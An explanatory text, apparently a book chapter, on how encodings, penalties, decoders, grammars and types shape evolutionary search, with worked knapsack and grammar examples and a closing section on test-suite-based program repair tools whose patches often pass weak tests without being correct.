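*Evolvability signatures of generative encodings* (Tarapore and Mouret, 2015) measures what mutations do under five encodings for a simulated six-legged robot. Three of the encodings move the legs with linked oscillators, which need only 23 numbers. The first stores these numbers directly, the second computes them with a CPPN, and the third adds feedback from the feet. The fourth encoding is a simplified HyperNEAT. The fifth uses single-unit pattern generators, in which a CPPN generates the whole movement cycle of each joint, and the cycle restarts when the foot touches the ground.

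Tarapore and Mouret took the best robot from each of 20 runs and mutated it 1,000 times. They recorded how much of the original's walking distance each mutant lost and how much its footstep pattern differed from the original's, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Encoding | Distance in 5 seconds | Median loss after mutation | Median change in gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators, direct | 1.92 m | 11.9% | 0.33 |
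| Oscillators, CPPN | 1.79 m | 12.7% | 0.36 |
| Oscillators, CPPN with feedback | 1.68 m | 16.6% | 0.74 |
| HyperNEAT | 2.93 m | 78.9% | 0.95 |
| Single-unit pattern generators | 2.78 m | 43.1% | 0.99 |

The first two rows describe the same kind of controller, for which the CPPN made little difference. Tarapore and Mouret suggest that 23 numbers are too few for gene reuse to matter, compared with the four-legged robot's 800 weights. HyperNEAT mutations produced very different gaits, but most barely moved the robot forward.

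The researchers then removed legs and let evolution continue. With one middle leg missing, robots with single-unit pattern generators typically regained 85% of their original distance in 373 generations. With both middle legs missing, they took 957. The other four encodings needed at least ten times as long in both tests. HyperNEAT recovered no faster than the direct encoding in these tests, so varied offspring help little if most of them can't walk. In a third test, with a middle leg and the opposite rear leg missing, the single-unit generators took about 8,500 generations and were not significantly faster than HyperNEAT.

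The same project also found an exploit that only some of the encodings could express. In preliminary runs, HyperNEAT robots covered long distances by vibrating all their legs together more than 20 times a second, which would have overtaxed a real robot's motors. The oscillator encodings could not produce this behaviour because Tarapore and Mouret had fixed their frequency at 1 Hz. For HyperNEAT, they averaged every four successive leg positions, which lowered the typical frequency to 2.44 Hz. The fixed frequency also excluded legitimate gaits with faster steps, which may explain much of the roughly one-metre gap by which the oscillator robots fell behind. Tarapore and Mouret warn that comparing the encodings on distance alone is biased for this reason.

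### Two encodings, two ways to fool a classifier

When an objective has many exploits, the encoding can influence which kind the search finds. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures to suit image classifiers, neural networks trained to name what a picture shows. The objective was the classifier's confidence that a picture belonged to a given class, and the search kept the best picture for each class. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures. They used one classifier trained on MNIST digits and another trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

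| Classifier | Direct encoding | CPPN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Static; median confidence 99.99% after 200 generations | Bars and strokes; 99.99% after 200 generations |
| ImageNet | Mostly static; 21.59% after 20,000 generations | Regular patterns; 88.11% after 5,000 generations |

On MNIST, both encodings fooled the classifier almost completely, but with different images. The direct encoding produced images that looked like television static. The CPPN produced shapes with some relation to the digit, such as vertical bars for a 1 and a low horizontal bar for a 2, although people could not recognise the digits in them.

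On ImageNet, the direct encoding fooled the classifier with at least 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, while the CPPN did so for many more. The CPPN's images often contained a distinctive detail of the object without the object itself, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a repeating grid of buttons for a remote control. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly. Repetition therefore tended to raise confidence, and a CPPN produces repetition very easily.

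A pixel-by-pixel encoding can express every picture that a CPPN can draw at the same size, so the direct search space contained all of these exploits. It also contained others, which Nguyen and colleagues found by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting all the pixels in whatever direction raised the score. These pictures reached 99.99% confidence on ImageNet, but they too were mostly unrecognisable, and they looked different from both evolved kinds. The direct encoding's low scores on ImageNet therefore reflect a search bias, which gradient ascent overcame.

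The CPPN could also express recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved many with the same encoding by choosing the ones they liked, and the ImageNet classifier's predictions for these often matched the names people had given them. When the classifier did the selecting instead of people, the search usually stopped at patterns that the classifier accepted but people could not recognise. A CPPN's regularity makes exploits such as static less likely, but it also makes a search better at finding regular exploits.

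Nguyen and colleagues then tried to repair the objective by retraining the classifiers with the CPPN pictures labelled as a separate "fooling" class. On MNIST this failed even after 15 rounds of retraining and evolving new pictures. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence in newly evolved pictures from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures into the fooling class, so it had partly learned to detect the encoding's style rather than the lack of a recognisable object. The researchers tested the retrained classifiers only against new CPPN pictures, so static or gradient ascent might still have fooled the ImageNet one.

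## Is it better to make bad solutions impossible or to penalise them?

A generative encoding makes some solutions unlikely without the designer naming them. Often, though, the designer can name what is unacceptable, such as a beam that bends too far or a load that is too heavy. The designer can then exclude those solutions from the encoding or penalise them in the objective. As with the 2 m height cap, both methods have the same best solution if the penalty is large enough, but a search may find it much more easily with one than with the other.

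A bag holds 10 units of weight, and a search should find the most valuable set that fits from items A (weight 6, value 10), B (weight 5, value 8) and C (weight 4, value 7). A solution is feasible if it satisfies every stated constraint, which here means weighing no more than 10. The best feasible packing is A and C, worth 17, followed by B and C, worth 15.

### Penalties as prices

Suppose the objective subtracts λ for each unit of excess weight. Taking only A and C scores 17. Adding B raises the value by 8 but puts the load 5 units over the limit, so taking all three scores 25 − 5λ, which is higher than 17 whenever λ is below 1.6.

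How high λ must be depends on the alternatives. Without C, the best feasible packing would be A alone, worth 10, while A and B together would score 18 − λ, so λ would have to exceed 8. To set λ just high enough, a designer would need to know roughly how good the best feasible solution is, which is what the search is meant to find out.

With several constraints, the usual form for a score to be maximised is

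score(x) = f(x) − Σ λⱼ vⱼ(x)^β,

where f is the original objective, vⱼ(x) is the amount by which x breaks constraint j, and β is often 1 or 2. A static penalty keeps the λⱼ fixed. Koziel and Michalewicz, in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Homomorphous Mappings, and Constrained Parameter Optimization*, review several alternatives. A dynamic penalty increases with the generation number t, for example by setting λ to (Ct)^α with constants C and α. An adaptive penalty uses a λ(t) that the program updates every generation in light of the last k generations. In the knapsack, it could start at λ = 1 and rise until overweight packings stopped winning.

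Some penalties are too weak because they grow too slowly as solutions break the limit by more. In *A Comparison of GAs Penalizing Infeasible Solutions and Repairing Infeasible Solutions*, He, Zhou and Yao (2008) analysed a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the excess weight in a bag. In their set-up, each item has a weight and a value between 1 and 5, and the bag has a capacity of 10, so at most ten items fit. With 100 items, taking everything adds at least 90 to the value of the best feasible packing, but the penalty is at most about 7.8. A search that always keeps its best candidate may therefore never accept the best feasible packing.

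### Infeasible solutions as stepping stones

A designer could avoid all this by choosing an enormous λ, but that can make the best solution harder to reach.

| Packing | Weight | λ = 1 | λ = 1.7 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 10 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| B and C | 9 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| A and B | 11 | 17 | 16.3 | 8 |
| All three | 15 | 20 | 16.5 | −25 |

Suppose a search adds or removes one item at a time and accepts only improvements. At λ = 10 it can get stuck at B and C, because removing either item loses value and adding A scores −25. At λ = 1.7, adding A raises the score from 15 to 16.5, and removing B then raises it to 17. For any λ between 1.6 and 1.75, every such search ends at A and C. Just above 1.75, it can get stuck at the overweight pair A and B. Evolutionary searches can also escape in other ways, such as changing two items at once, but they have the same problem.

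In *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, Deb (1998) showed how a penalty's strength affects the search on a standard engineering problem, choosing four dimensions of a welded beam to minimise its cost under five constraints. The best known cost is 2.38. With a weak static penalty, 13 of 50 runs found no feasible design, and only three came within 10% of the best known cost. With strong penalties, every run found a feasible design, but for most of these penalties even the best design from the 50 runs cost over 50% more than the best known. The first feasible design to appear had such an advantage over infeasible ones that its copies took over the population.

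Deb's alternative compares candidates in pairs and never adds cost and violation together, so it needs no λ:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective wins.
3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

When Deb combined these rules with real-number genotypes and a method for keeping the population diverse, 28 of 50 runs came within 1% of the best known cost. Longer runs with added mutation all came within 0.1%. But with the same rules and a binary encoding, no run came within 50%, so the encoding and its operators accounted for much of the improvement. Deb's explanation is that crossover on binary strings often fails to produce feasible children from feasible parents, while the real-number version can keep children close to their parents.

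In the knapsack, Deb's rules would work like a very large penalty. Even an empty bag would rank above an overweight one, and the one-item search would again get stuck at B and C. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, let some infeasible candidates survive so that the search can pass through them to reach better feasible ones. Their program sorts the population by repeatedly comparing neighbours in a list. If both are feasible, the one with the better objective ranks higher. Otherwise, the program compares their objectives with probability P and their violations with probability 1 − P.

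Runarsson and Yao tested stochastic ranking on 13 benchmark problems, with 30 runs on each. P is the probability of comparing two candidates by objective value alone when at least one is infeasible. With P = 0.45, all 30 runs found the optimum on six problems. With P = 0, which ranks every infeasible candidate below every feasible one, results were worse on six problems and about the same on the rest. Raising P slightly, to 0.475, improved most results, but on one problem only 6 of the 30 runs then found a feasible solution. They also tried a dynamic penalty in the same search. It did worse than stochastic ranking on ten problems under one setting and better on only one problem under another.

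### Repair and decoders

A repair procedure changes an infeasible candidate until it is feasible. If a bag is overweight, a greedy procedure removes the item with the least value per unit of weight. In the example, that item is B, with a ratio of 1.60, compared with 1.67 for A and 1.75 for C. Repairing the full set this way gives the best packing, whereas removing items at random might leave B and C.

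He and colleagues proved that repairing invalid solutions is more efficient than penalising them on two kinds of random knapsack problem, one with a very small capacity and one where the knapsack holds half the total weight of the items. Their proofs cover a simple algorithm without crossover. In Michalewicz's earlier experiments, a logarithmic penalty had done best on the half-capacity kind, but He and colleagues ran a further experiment that supported their theory.

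A decoder maps every genotype to a feasible solution. For a knapsack, the genotype can be an order of the items, and the decoder goes through them in that order, adding each one that still fits, so no order can break the weight limit. In the example, the three orders that put A before B give A and C, worth 17, and the other three give B and C, worth 15. A grammar that generates only valid programs is also a decoder.

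The ordering decoder can express only two of the six feasible packings (counting the empty bag). The other four all have room for another item. Raidl and Gottlieb (2004), in *Empirical Analysis of Locality, Heritability and Heuristic Bias in Evolutionary Algorithms*, explain that leaving them out helps because the best packing always lies on the boundary of the feasible region, where nothing more fits. But leaving them out is also an extra specification, since someone who wants spare room in the bag can no longer get A alone.

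Decoders are often redundant. Ten items have 3,628,800 orders but only 1,024 subsets, so many genotypes must give the same packing. This enlarges the search space without adding solutions, but it can help if good packings have more genotypes than poor ones. A direct encoding can also favour good packings in this way. Raidl and Gottlieb describe a method that stores a yes or no for each item, repairs overweight bags greedily, then fills the remaining room with the most efficient items that fit. In the example, six of the eight genotypes then lead to 17 and two to 15. Raidl and Gottlieb considered a version of this method the most effective evolutionary algorithm for knapsacks with several constraints.

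Koziel and Michalewicz list five properties of a good decoder. Every feasible solution should have a genotype, every genotype should give a feasible solution, and all solutions should have equally many genotypes. The decoder should also be fast and have good locality. They record an objection from a colleague, Davis, that the third requirement is too strong, since a decoder may do well to leave out obviously inferior solutions. The ordering decoder leaves out such solutions.

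### Prüfer numbers

Prüfer numbers have four of these five properties and still make a poor encoding. They describe spanning trees, networks that connect n points without loops. Every string of n − 2 labels represents exactly one tree, so the encoding has no redundancy and no infeasible genotypes.

The decoder counts how often each label appears and assigns each point one more link than its count. It repeatedly takes the lowest-numbered point that needs one more link and connects it to the next label in the string. Finally, it links the two points that remain. With six points, the string 2233 gives the links 1–2, 2–4, 2–3, 3–5 and 3–6. Changing the last digit to 1 gives 2–4, 2–5, 2–3, 1–3 and 1–6. Only two of the five original links remain, because the change gives point 1 a second link and point 3 one fewer, which alters the order in which the decoder connects the points.

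Gottlieb, Julstrom and colleagues, in *Prüfer Numbers*, compared this encoding with others on four kinds of network problem. These are some of their results, as averages over repeated runs, with lower numbers better:

| Problem | Prüfer numbers | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest tree with at most 5 links per point, 50 points | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| The same, 200 points | 80.5 | 18.4 |
| Transport plan, 8 sources and 12 destinations | 0% above best known | 0% |
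| Transport plan, 50 sources and 100 destinations | 70.4% above best known | 1.0% |

In all four rows, the best alternative was a plain list of links with operators designed to preserve them, though a third encoding did equally well on the small transport problem. In the first two rows, the algorithms differed only in the encoding and its operators, so the comparison isolates their effect. The result on the small transport problem may explain why some researchers had praised Prüfer numbers, since almost any encoding can solve a small enough instance. Gottlieb and colleagues add that Prüfer numbers have good locality near star-shaped trees, in which one point connects to all the others. When the search had to reproduce a given 32-point tree, it succeeded only if that tree was a star.

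Other decoders from strings to trees can do better. Julstrom, in *The Blob Code is Competitive with Edge-Sets in Genetic Algorithms*, found that one such decoder, the Blob Code, gave results competitive with representing trees as sets of links on one network problem. For knapsacks, Gottlieb and Raidl, in *Characterizing Locality in Decoder-Based EAs*, concluded that strong locality is necessary for high performance, though they tested only a selection of decoders for one problem.

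### A decoder for continuous designs

Weights and lengths vary continuously, so a decoder cannot simply add items until none fits. Koziel and Michalewicz built one for this case, which they call a homomorphous mapping. The designer states a lower and an upper limit for each of n variables, plus any further constraints, and the program finds one feasible design r to use as a reference point. A genotype y is a list of n numbers between −1 and 1. The decoder then works as follows:

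1. It draws a line from r, in the direction given by y, to a point s where the line meets the limits on the variables.
2. It finds the fraction t₀ of this line at which the design stops being feasible.
3. It places the design at x = r + m t₀ (s − r), where m is the largest number in y, ignoring signs.

With m = 0.5, the design lies halfway between r and the edge of the feasible region. If the line leaves the feasible region and re-enters it, the decoder joins the feasible stretches end to end before measuring. Suppose a line of length 10 is feasible from 0 to 4 and from 7 to 9, for 6 units in all. Then m = 0.66 gives the point 3.96, but m = 0.68 gives 7.08. The mapping has good locality when the feasible region is convex (any straight line between two feasible designs stays feasible), but it can lose that locality when the region has gaps.

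To find the gaps, the program divides each line into 20 parts and assumes that each constraint changes from satisfied to broken, or back, at most once in each part. The program could miss a very narrow gap, so the guarantee of feasibility depends on the number of parts. Finding the edges also takes time. Including the constraints multiplied the running time by between 1.6 and 2.8 on ten test problems, and by 103 on a problem whose feasible region consisted of 729 separate spheres.

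The method gave satisfactory results on ten of 11 test problems and none on the other, which had three equality constraints. It also often stopped short of optima at the edge of the feasible region. In one problem, the optimum lies where all six constraints reach their limits, so a genotype has to encode exactly the right direction and the full distance to the edge. The average result after 20,000 generations was 8,164, compared with a minimum of 7,049.

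Runarsson and Yao compared stochastic ranking directly with these results. They evaluated at most 350,000 candidates per run, against 1.4 million for the decoder, and report significantly better results on all but one problem. The averages on three of the problems were:

| Problem | Best known value | Decoder | Stochastic ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2 (maximise) | 0.8036 | 0.7967 | 0.7820 |
| G5 (minimise) | 5,126.5 | No result | 5,128.8 |
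| G6 (minimise) | −6,961.8 | −6,342.6 | −6,875.9 |

The two methods used different search algorithms, which probably explains part of the difference in their results. When Koziel and Michalewicz changed only how their algorithm selected parents and kept its best candidates, it found the optimum of G6 in almost every run. The comparison still shows that a search can visit infeasible candidates and end with a good feasible one. Visiting them is harmless in a simulation if the program checks the final answer. In other settings, trying a candidate can itself do damage, so some systems block unsafe actions while an agent is running.

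Excluding infeasible designs is also attractive when the limit is absolute and a good decoder exists. Photonic chips, which guide light through tiny patterns of material, are a recent example. A chip foundry sets minimum widths for the features in a pattern and the gaps between them, and these apply however well a design transmits light. *Inverse Design of Photonic Devices with Strict Foundry Fabrication Constraints* (Schubert, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the optimiser varies an unrestricted array of numbers. A generator turns the array into a layout by painting both material and empty space with a brush of the minimum size, so every candidate meets the width and spacing rules. The painting happens in all-or-nothing steps, so the optimiser has no useful slope to follow. The method therefore calculates its adjustments as if the generator were smooth.

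### Errors in the stated constraints

Penalties and decoders both work from the constraints as written. The photonic generator enforces minimum widths but does nothing about manufacturing problems its rules leave out. Even a deliberate approximation can change the answer. When Runarsson and Yao replaced each equality constraint with a narrow tolerance, their best result on G5 was 5,126.497, slightly better than the true optimum of 5,126.498.

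A larger error appeared in G4, a problem with five variables and a known minimum of −30,665.5. A 1994 paper by Homaifar and colleagues had misprinted one coefficient in a constraint as 0.00026 instead of 0.0006262, and a later survey repeated the mistake. Koziel and Michalewicz noticed it when their decoder, which was supposed to produce only feasible designs, returned a score of −31,021.3. The constraint limits a certain quantity to 92, and the winning design came to 91.9995 under the misprinted formula but 93.28 under the correct one. A penalty based on the misprinted formula would have been zero for this design.

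## What do grammars and types rule out in evolved programs?

Most strings of symbols are not working programs, so anyone who evolves programs must decide how to handle the broken ones. Genetic programming applies the evolutionary loop to programs, which it usually stores as trees. The tree for x + 2 has `+` at the root and `x` and `2` as its leaves. The designer chooses the functions and leaves, which together are called primitives. As Langdon (2008) describes it, genetic programming starts with random programs built from these primitives and executes each one to score it. Crossover replaces a random branch of one parent with a branch from another, and mutation replaces a branch with a new random one.

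The primitives already impose a language bias. With `+`, `-`, `*`, `/`, `x` and a few whole numbers, a search can build ratios of polynomials, but it can only approximate eˣ.

### Closure

Crossover can put any branch under any function. Standard genetic programming therefore requires closure, which means every function must accept any value a branch can produce and must never crash. Designers usually get closure by altering the functions. An `if` needs a condition that is true or false, so a designer might count negative numbers as false and all others as true. Division by zero would cause an error, so "protected" division commonly returns 1 when the divisor is zero.

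These conventions change what the evolved programs mean. A program that computes average speed with protected division returns a speed of 1 when the distance is 100 km and the time is zero. Evolution can also use the convention to produce the constant 1, since `x / x` returns 1 even when x is zero. Closure also allows meaningless operations, such as adding 3 to the answer to "is there food ahead?"

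### Types

David Montana's strongly typed genetic programming drops the requirement that every function accept any value that a leaf or another function can produce. The designer assigns a type, such as number or truth value, to each leaf and to each function's arguments and result. The system follows these types when it builds random trees, and crossover swaps only branches of the same type.

A small invented example shows roughly how much this excludes. The leaves are the numbers `x` and `1` and the truth value `food_ahead`. The functions are `+`, `<` and an `if` that takes a truth value and two numbers. The program must return a number.

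| Levels of functions allowed | All trees | Well-typed trees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 10 | 1 in 5 |
| 2 | 115,203 | 602 | 1 in 191 |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 37 million | 1 in 41 million |

Montana expected a smaller search space to require less searching. *Strongly typed genetic programming in evolving cooperation strategies* (Haynes, Wainwright and colleagues, 1995) tested this on a pursuit problem, in which several predators must catch a prey on a grid. The typed system evolved significantly better programs than the untyped one, and people found them easier to understand. The predators could catch the prey without sensing each other's positions or communicating.

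However, the difficulty of the search depends on how common good programs are among those that remain and whether small improvements lead to them, so making the search space 41 million times smaller does not make the search 41 million times easier. Along with useless programs, types remove ill-typed programs that closure would allow to run and that may be steps toward a good one, much as an overweight bag was a useful step in the knapsack search.

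Types can also let a designer include more in the search space. Pantridge (2022) evolved type-safe programs with a Hindley-Milner type system, the kind that underlies several functional programming languages. These programs can use arbitrary data types and functions from existing codebases. Without types, each added function would create a great many meaningless combinations.

### Grammars

Whigham (1995), in *Grammatically-based Genetic Programming*, used a context-free grammar instead, which is a list of rules for what may replace each symbol. A very small one is:

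`e ::= e o e | x | 1`

`o ::= + | *`

The vertical bars separate the choices. A program starts as the single symbol `e` and is complete when no `e` or `o` is left. Whigham's genotype is a derivation tree, which records the rule used to replace each symbol. Crossover may swap one `e` branch for another, but never an `e` branch for an `o` branch, so the offspring always follow the grammar.

A grammar can enforce simple types by having one symbol per type. It can also fix the overall form of a program, for example by requiring every candidate to be a wave of the form a sin(bt). Whigham tried grammars of different strictness on the 6-multiplexer, a standard problem in which two address inputs determine which of four data inputs a program should return. The problem became easier as the grammar became stricter.

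A program made of one `if` with another `if` in each of its two branches has seven blanks to fill with inputs. If any of the six inputs can go in any blank, there are 279,936 possible programs, and two of them are correct. If the grammar allows only address inputs as conditions and only data inputs as results, there are 2,048, including the same two correct ones. But whoever wrote that grammar already knew that the address inputs select among the data inputs, which is most of the solution.

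Physical units are a less problem-specific kind of knowledge. They matter in symbolic regression, where the search looks for a formula that fits a set of measurements. An invented grammar for the distance an object falls might give each kind of quantity its own symbol:

`length ::= length + length | speed * time | h`

`speed ::= speed + speed | acceleration * time | v`

`acceleration ::= g`

`time ::= t`

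With units built into the grammar, no candidate can add a speed to a time, even if the sum happens to fit the data. The grammar can produce `g * t * t`, which has units of length, but an object dropped from rest falls only half that distance. After two seconds it has fallen 19.6 m, while the formula gives 39.2 m. The grammar can't express the correct formula until the designer adds a rule for multiplying a length by a plain number. With that rule, the grammar allows both formulas, and the search must use the data to choose between them.

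A unit grammar also rejects some useful formulas. A British rule of thumb for drivers gives the stopping distance in feet as the speed in miles per hour plus a twentieth of the speed squared. It works only because its constants have unstated units, so a grammar that treats all constants as plain numbers would exclude it.

### Grammatical evolution

Whigham's system needs crossover and mutation operators that follow the grammar. *Grammatical Evolution* (Ryan, Collins and O Neill, 1998) avoids them by making the genotype a plain string of numbers, called codons, which a decoder turns into a program using the grammar. Any ordinary genetic algorithm can then search these strings.

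The decoder always replaces the leftmost unfinished symbol. It divides the next codon by the number of choices for that symbol and uses the remainder to pick one, counting from 0. With the small grammar above, the codons 6, 4, 3, 8 give:

| Codon | Symbol to replace | Remainder | Program so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | `e` | 6 mod 3 = 0 | `e o e` |
| 4 | `e` | 4 mod 3 = 1 | `x o e` |
| 3 | `o` | 3 mod 2 = 1 | `x * e` |
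| 8 | `e` | 8 mod 3 = 2 | `x * 1` |

Changing the first codon from 6 to 7, which takes a single bit, picks choice 1, so the program is just `x` and the decoder never reads the other three codons. Changing the second codon from 4 to 3 instead makes the decoder expand `e` into `e o e` twice more and run out of codons with most of the program unfinished. *Grammatical Evolution* (O'Neill and Ryan, 2001) describes a version in which the decoder then returns to the first codon and continues, but with these codons the program grows on every pass and never ends. Such a genotype gets the lowest possible score.

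The encoding in grammatical evolution therefore has low locality. In Whigham's trees, a mutation near the root can change much of the program, but it stays within its own branch. In grammatical evolution, a mutation can change which symbol each later codon applies to, and so what those codons mean. Crossover has the same problem, because a codon that meant `1` in one parent may mean `+` in the child.

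O'Neill and Ryan saw an advantage in the many-to-one mapping because mutations that leave the program unchanged can preserve variety in the population. The share of mutations that do this depends on how many choices the grammar gives a symbol. If a symbol has four choices, only the last two bits of their eight-bit codons affect the remainder, so six of the eight possible bit flips change nothing. Every flip changes the choice if there are three. A designer who adds a fourth option to a three-option rule therefore makes most mutations to the codons that select from it have no effect on the program, probably without intending to.

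### Equivalent grammars, different results

Many grammars can describe the same set of programs. In Whigham's terms, these grammars have the same language bias but may have very different search biases. Nicolau and Agapitos, in *Understanding Grammatical Evolution*, begin with a typical grammar for formulas in which the symbol `e` can be expanded in four ways. Three create two new copies of `e`, and the fourth ends the growth by producing `v`, which becomes `x` or `1.0`.

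If the codons are random, the chance q that an `e` ever turns into a finished formula satisfies

q = 1/4 + (3/4) q²,

because it either ends at once or produces two more symbols that must both finish. The solution that applies is q = 1/3, so two thirds of random genotypes would fail even if they were endlessly long. Listing the ending choice three times instead of once raises q to 1. This does not add or remove a single program, although half of all random genotypes now give nothing but `x` or `1.0`.

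The original grammar has another hidden bias. The codons that end the growth of `e` leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so they are all odd, and odd codons turn `v` into `1.0` rather than `x`. When Nicolau and Agapitos ran evolution and gave every program that finished the same good score, genotypes filled up with these codons and `1.0` became much more common than `x`, although nothing in the objective favoured it.

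They then wrote seven versions of the grammar for each of 16 problems and ran grammatical evolution 100 times with each version. The table shows how often, out of 96 comparisons with the other six versions, each version had significantly better final scores on the training data. The last column is for runs that began with carefully constructed programs instead of random codons.

| Version of the grammar | Random start | Constructed start |
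|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 |
| Balanced between growing and ending | 7 | 3 |
| Balanced, with the hidden links removed | 7 | 4 |
| Reduced to as few symbols as possible | 48 | 30 |
| The same, with operators equally likely | 45 | 32 |
| The same, with operators written first | 42 | 27 |
| Compromise with slightly more symbols | 27 | 23 |

Reducing the number of symbols helped most, because a codon that can apply to fewer symbols has fewer possible meanings. But the resulting grammars can be enormous. One had 17,498 rules, while the compromise version for the same problem had 17. The differences were also much smaller on data not used in the search. With a random start, the first reduced version won 21 of 66 comparisons on this data and the original won 15.

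These results bear on a long-running dispute over whether grammatical evolution does much better than random search. Critics had reported that it does not, and Nicolau and Agapitos blame most of those reports on badly designed grammars and poor experimental set-ups. Dick and Whigham (2022), in *Initialisation and Grammar Design in Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Computation*, tested this defence by giving the improved grammars and initialisation methods to two other searches as well. One was Whigham's tree-based system, and the other simply generated 25,050 programs, about as many as the evolutionary runs evaluated, and kept the best.

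Grammatical evolution still behaved much like random search on five of the six formula-fitting problems, including the two tested with all seven versions of the grammar. The exception was Tower, a set of chemical measurements. The tree-based system was generally the best at fitting the training data and the least sensitive to the grammar, though on two problems it overfitted and did badly on new data. Whigham invented the tree-based approach, so both sides have a stake in the result, but this is the more informative comparison because it includes random search. A better grammar can improve grammatical evolution just by making good programs more common, which also helps random search.

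The tree-based system failed badly on two tasks because of limits on tree depth, not because of the grammar as such. In a shape-drawing task, the best solutions under two of the grammars needed derivation trees about 20 levels deep, but the settings capped trees at 17. In a task that involved steering a simulated ant, mutation could never create an `if` statement, which needed at least five levels, because the settings limited new branches from mutation to four. Dick and Whigham had taken these limits from ordinary genetic programming, where trees are shallower because they don't record the grammar rules. Results improved markedly once they removed the cap on tree depth and let the mutation limit adjust itself. They say they recognised the first problem only because they already knew what the best solutions looked like.

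### A grammar that contains the answer

In the ant task, called the Santa Fe trail, the ant must find 89 pieces of food on a 32 by 32 grid within a limited number of steps. It can turn left, turn right, move forward, and check whether food is directly ahead.

In an early grammar for this problem, each branch of an `if` could hold only a single action or a nested `if`. Later versions allowed a sequence of actions there. According to Nicolau and Agapitos, the original grammar was incorrect and had to be corrected twice, and later papers kept using versions that do not match the original problem. Researchers who compared their results with earlier ones were sometimes comparing searches over different sets of programs.

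Dick and Whigham wrote a new grammar after studying solutions evolved under the older ones. It limits programs to eight lines, each giving one action for when food is ahead and one for when it is not. That leaves about 48 million programs. With this grammar, every method they tried was effective, including random search.

The researchers present this as a benefit of designing grammars to suit the problem instead of the algorithm, and it is one for someone who just needs a working ant. But it would be misleading as evidence about search methods, because the researchers did much of the searching before the run, when they read the earlier solutions. The new grammar also excludes nested conditions and anything longer than eight lines. The researchers knew that good solutions didn't need these, but a designer facing a new problem would have to guess what to exclude.

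### Valid programs that are wrong

A type or grammar rules out only the mistakes it can describe. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list. If its type specifies only that the input is a list and the output is a number, a function that always returns 0 is acceptable. A stricter type might require the result to be a member of the list, but a function that always returns the first member would still satisfy it. If the type also requires the result to be at least as large as every other member, only correct functions remain.

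Some type systems can express this last requirement, and in principle a whole specification. If a type expressed the whole specification, every program of that type would be a solution, and evolution would not need to choose among them. But finding one such program would be as hard as the original problem, and any error in the type would carry over to every program that satisfied it.

Language models can write code under the same kinds of restriction. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. In constrained decoding, a separate program blocks each token that could not lead to a legal result and rescales the remaining probabilities. A context-free grammar can ensure that brackets match and statements are complete, but it cannot keep track of which variables the code has declared. A type checker can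 do that, and can also block a text variable where the code needs a number.

Blocking illegal tokens one at a time adds its own search bias. Suppose a model begins a formula with `x` 90% of the time and with `1` 10% of the time. After `x`, it gives a power a 99% probability and `*` a 1% probability, but the grammar doesn't allow powers. After `1`, it always writes `+`. The filter acts only after the model has written `x`, so 90% of the formulas will begin with `x *`. If the model instead wrote whole formulas freely and a program discarded the illegal ones, only about 8% of the remaining formulas would begin that way. Both procedures allow the same formulas, but the first mostly returns formulas that begin with `x *`, which the model would write less than 1% of the time without the filter.

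## Do richer program-repair languages fix more bugs or fool more tests?

Automated program repair starts with a program that mostly works and searches for a small edit, or patch, that removes a bug. The encoding is the tool's patch language, the set of edits it can describe. The designer has to decide how rich to make this language.

Generate-and-validate repair tools use a test suite as the evaluator. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the others pass. The tool selects statements that the failing tests run and the passing tests mostly don't, edits them, and runs the tests on each edited program. A patch that passes every test is called plausible. It is correct only if it also removes the bug without breaking behavior that the tests don't check.

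Suppose a shop's program should refuse orders of more than 100 items but also refuses orders of exactly 100, because a programmer wrote `if (n >= 100) refuse();`. The test for an order of 100 items fails, and all the other tests use smaller orders. The correct fix is to change `>=` to `>`. Deleting the check also makes every test pass, so the deletion is plausible, but the program will then accept an order for a million items.

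### Four tools and their patch languages

| Tool | Edits it can express | A plausible patch for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Delete statements, or insert statements copied from elsewhere in the program | Delete the check |
| Kali | Delete a line or block, force a condition to be true or false, insert a `return` | Force the condition to be false |
| SPR and Prophet | Add or loosen conditions, insert conditional exits, initialise memory, replace a variable, function or constant, copy a statement and change a value in it | `if (n >= 100 && n != 100)` |

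GenProg uses genetic programming and scores each patch by the number of tests it passes. It could repair the shop's program only if a correct version of the check already existed elsewhere in the code. SPR and Prophet share a patch language but try patches in different orders. To build a new condition, they compare a variable with a value it took during a failing test. This produces the correct condition `n != 100`. But if the failing test used customer number 7, it can also produce `customer != 7`, which passes the tests but lets customer 7 order any quantity.

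If 20 variables are in scope, each with a different value in the failing test, there are 20 plausible patches of this kind and only one is correct. Adding `<`, `>` and comparisons between two variables to the language raises the number of plausible patches to 440, of which two are correct. The richer language can express a new correct patch, `n > 100`, but the share of plausible patches that are correct falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 220.

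### A tool that only deletes code

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that the tool had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches and found plausible ones for only 18 defects and correct ones for 2.

The drop from 55 to 18 came from errors in the testing set-up. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited normally, not that its output was correct. A php script ran the tests for the php interpreter, and the set-up executed that script on the patched interpreter, so a patch could make a failed test look like a pass.

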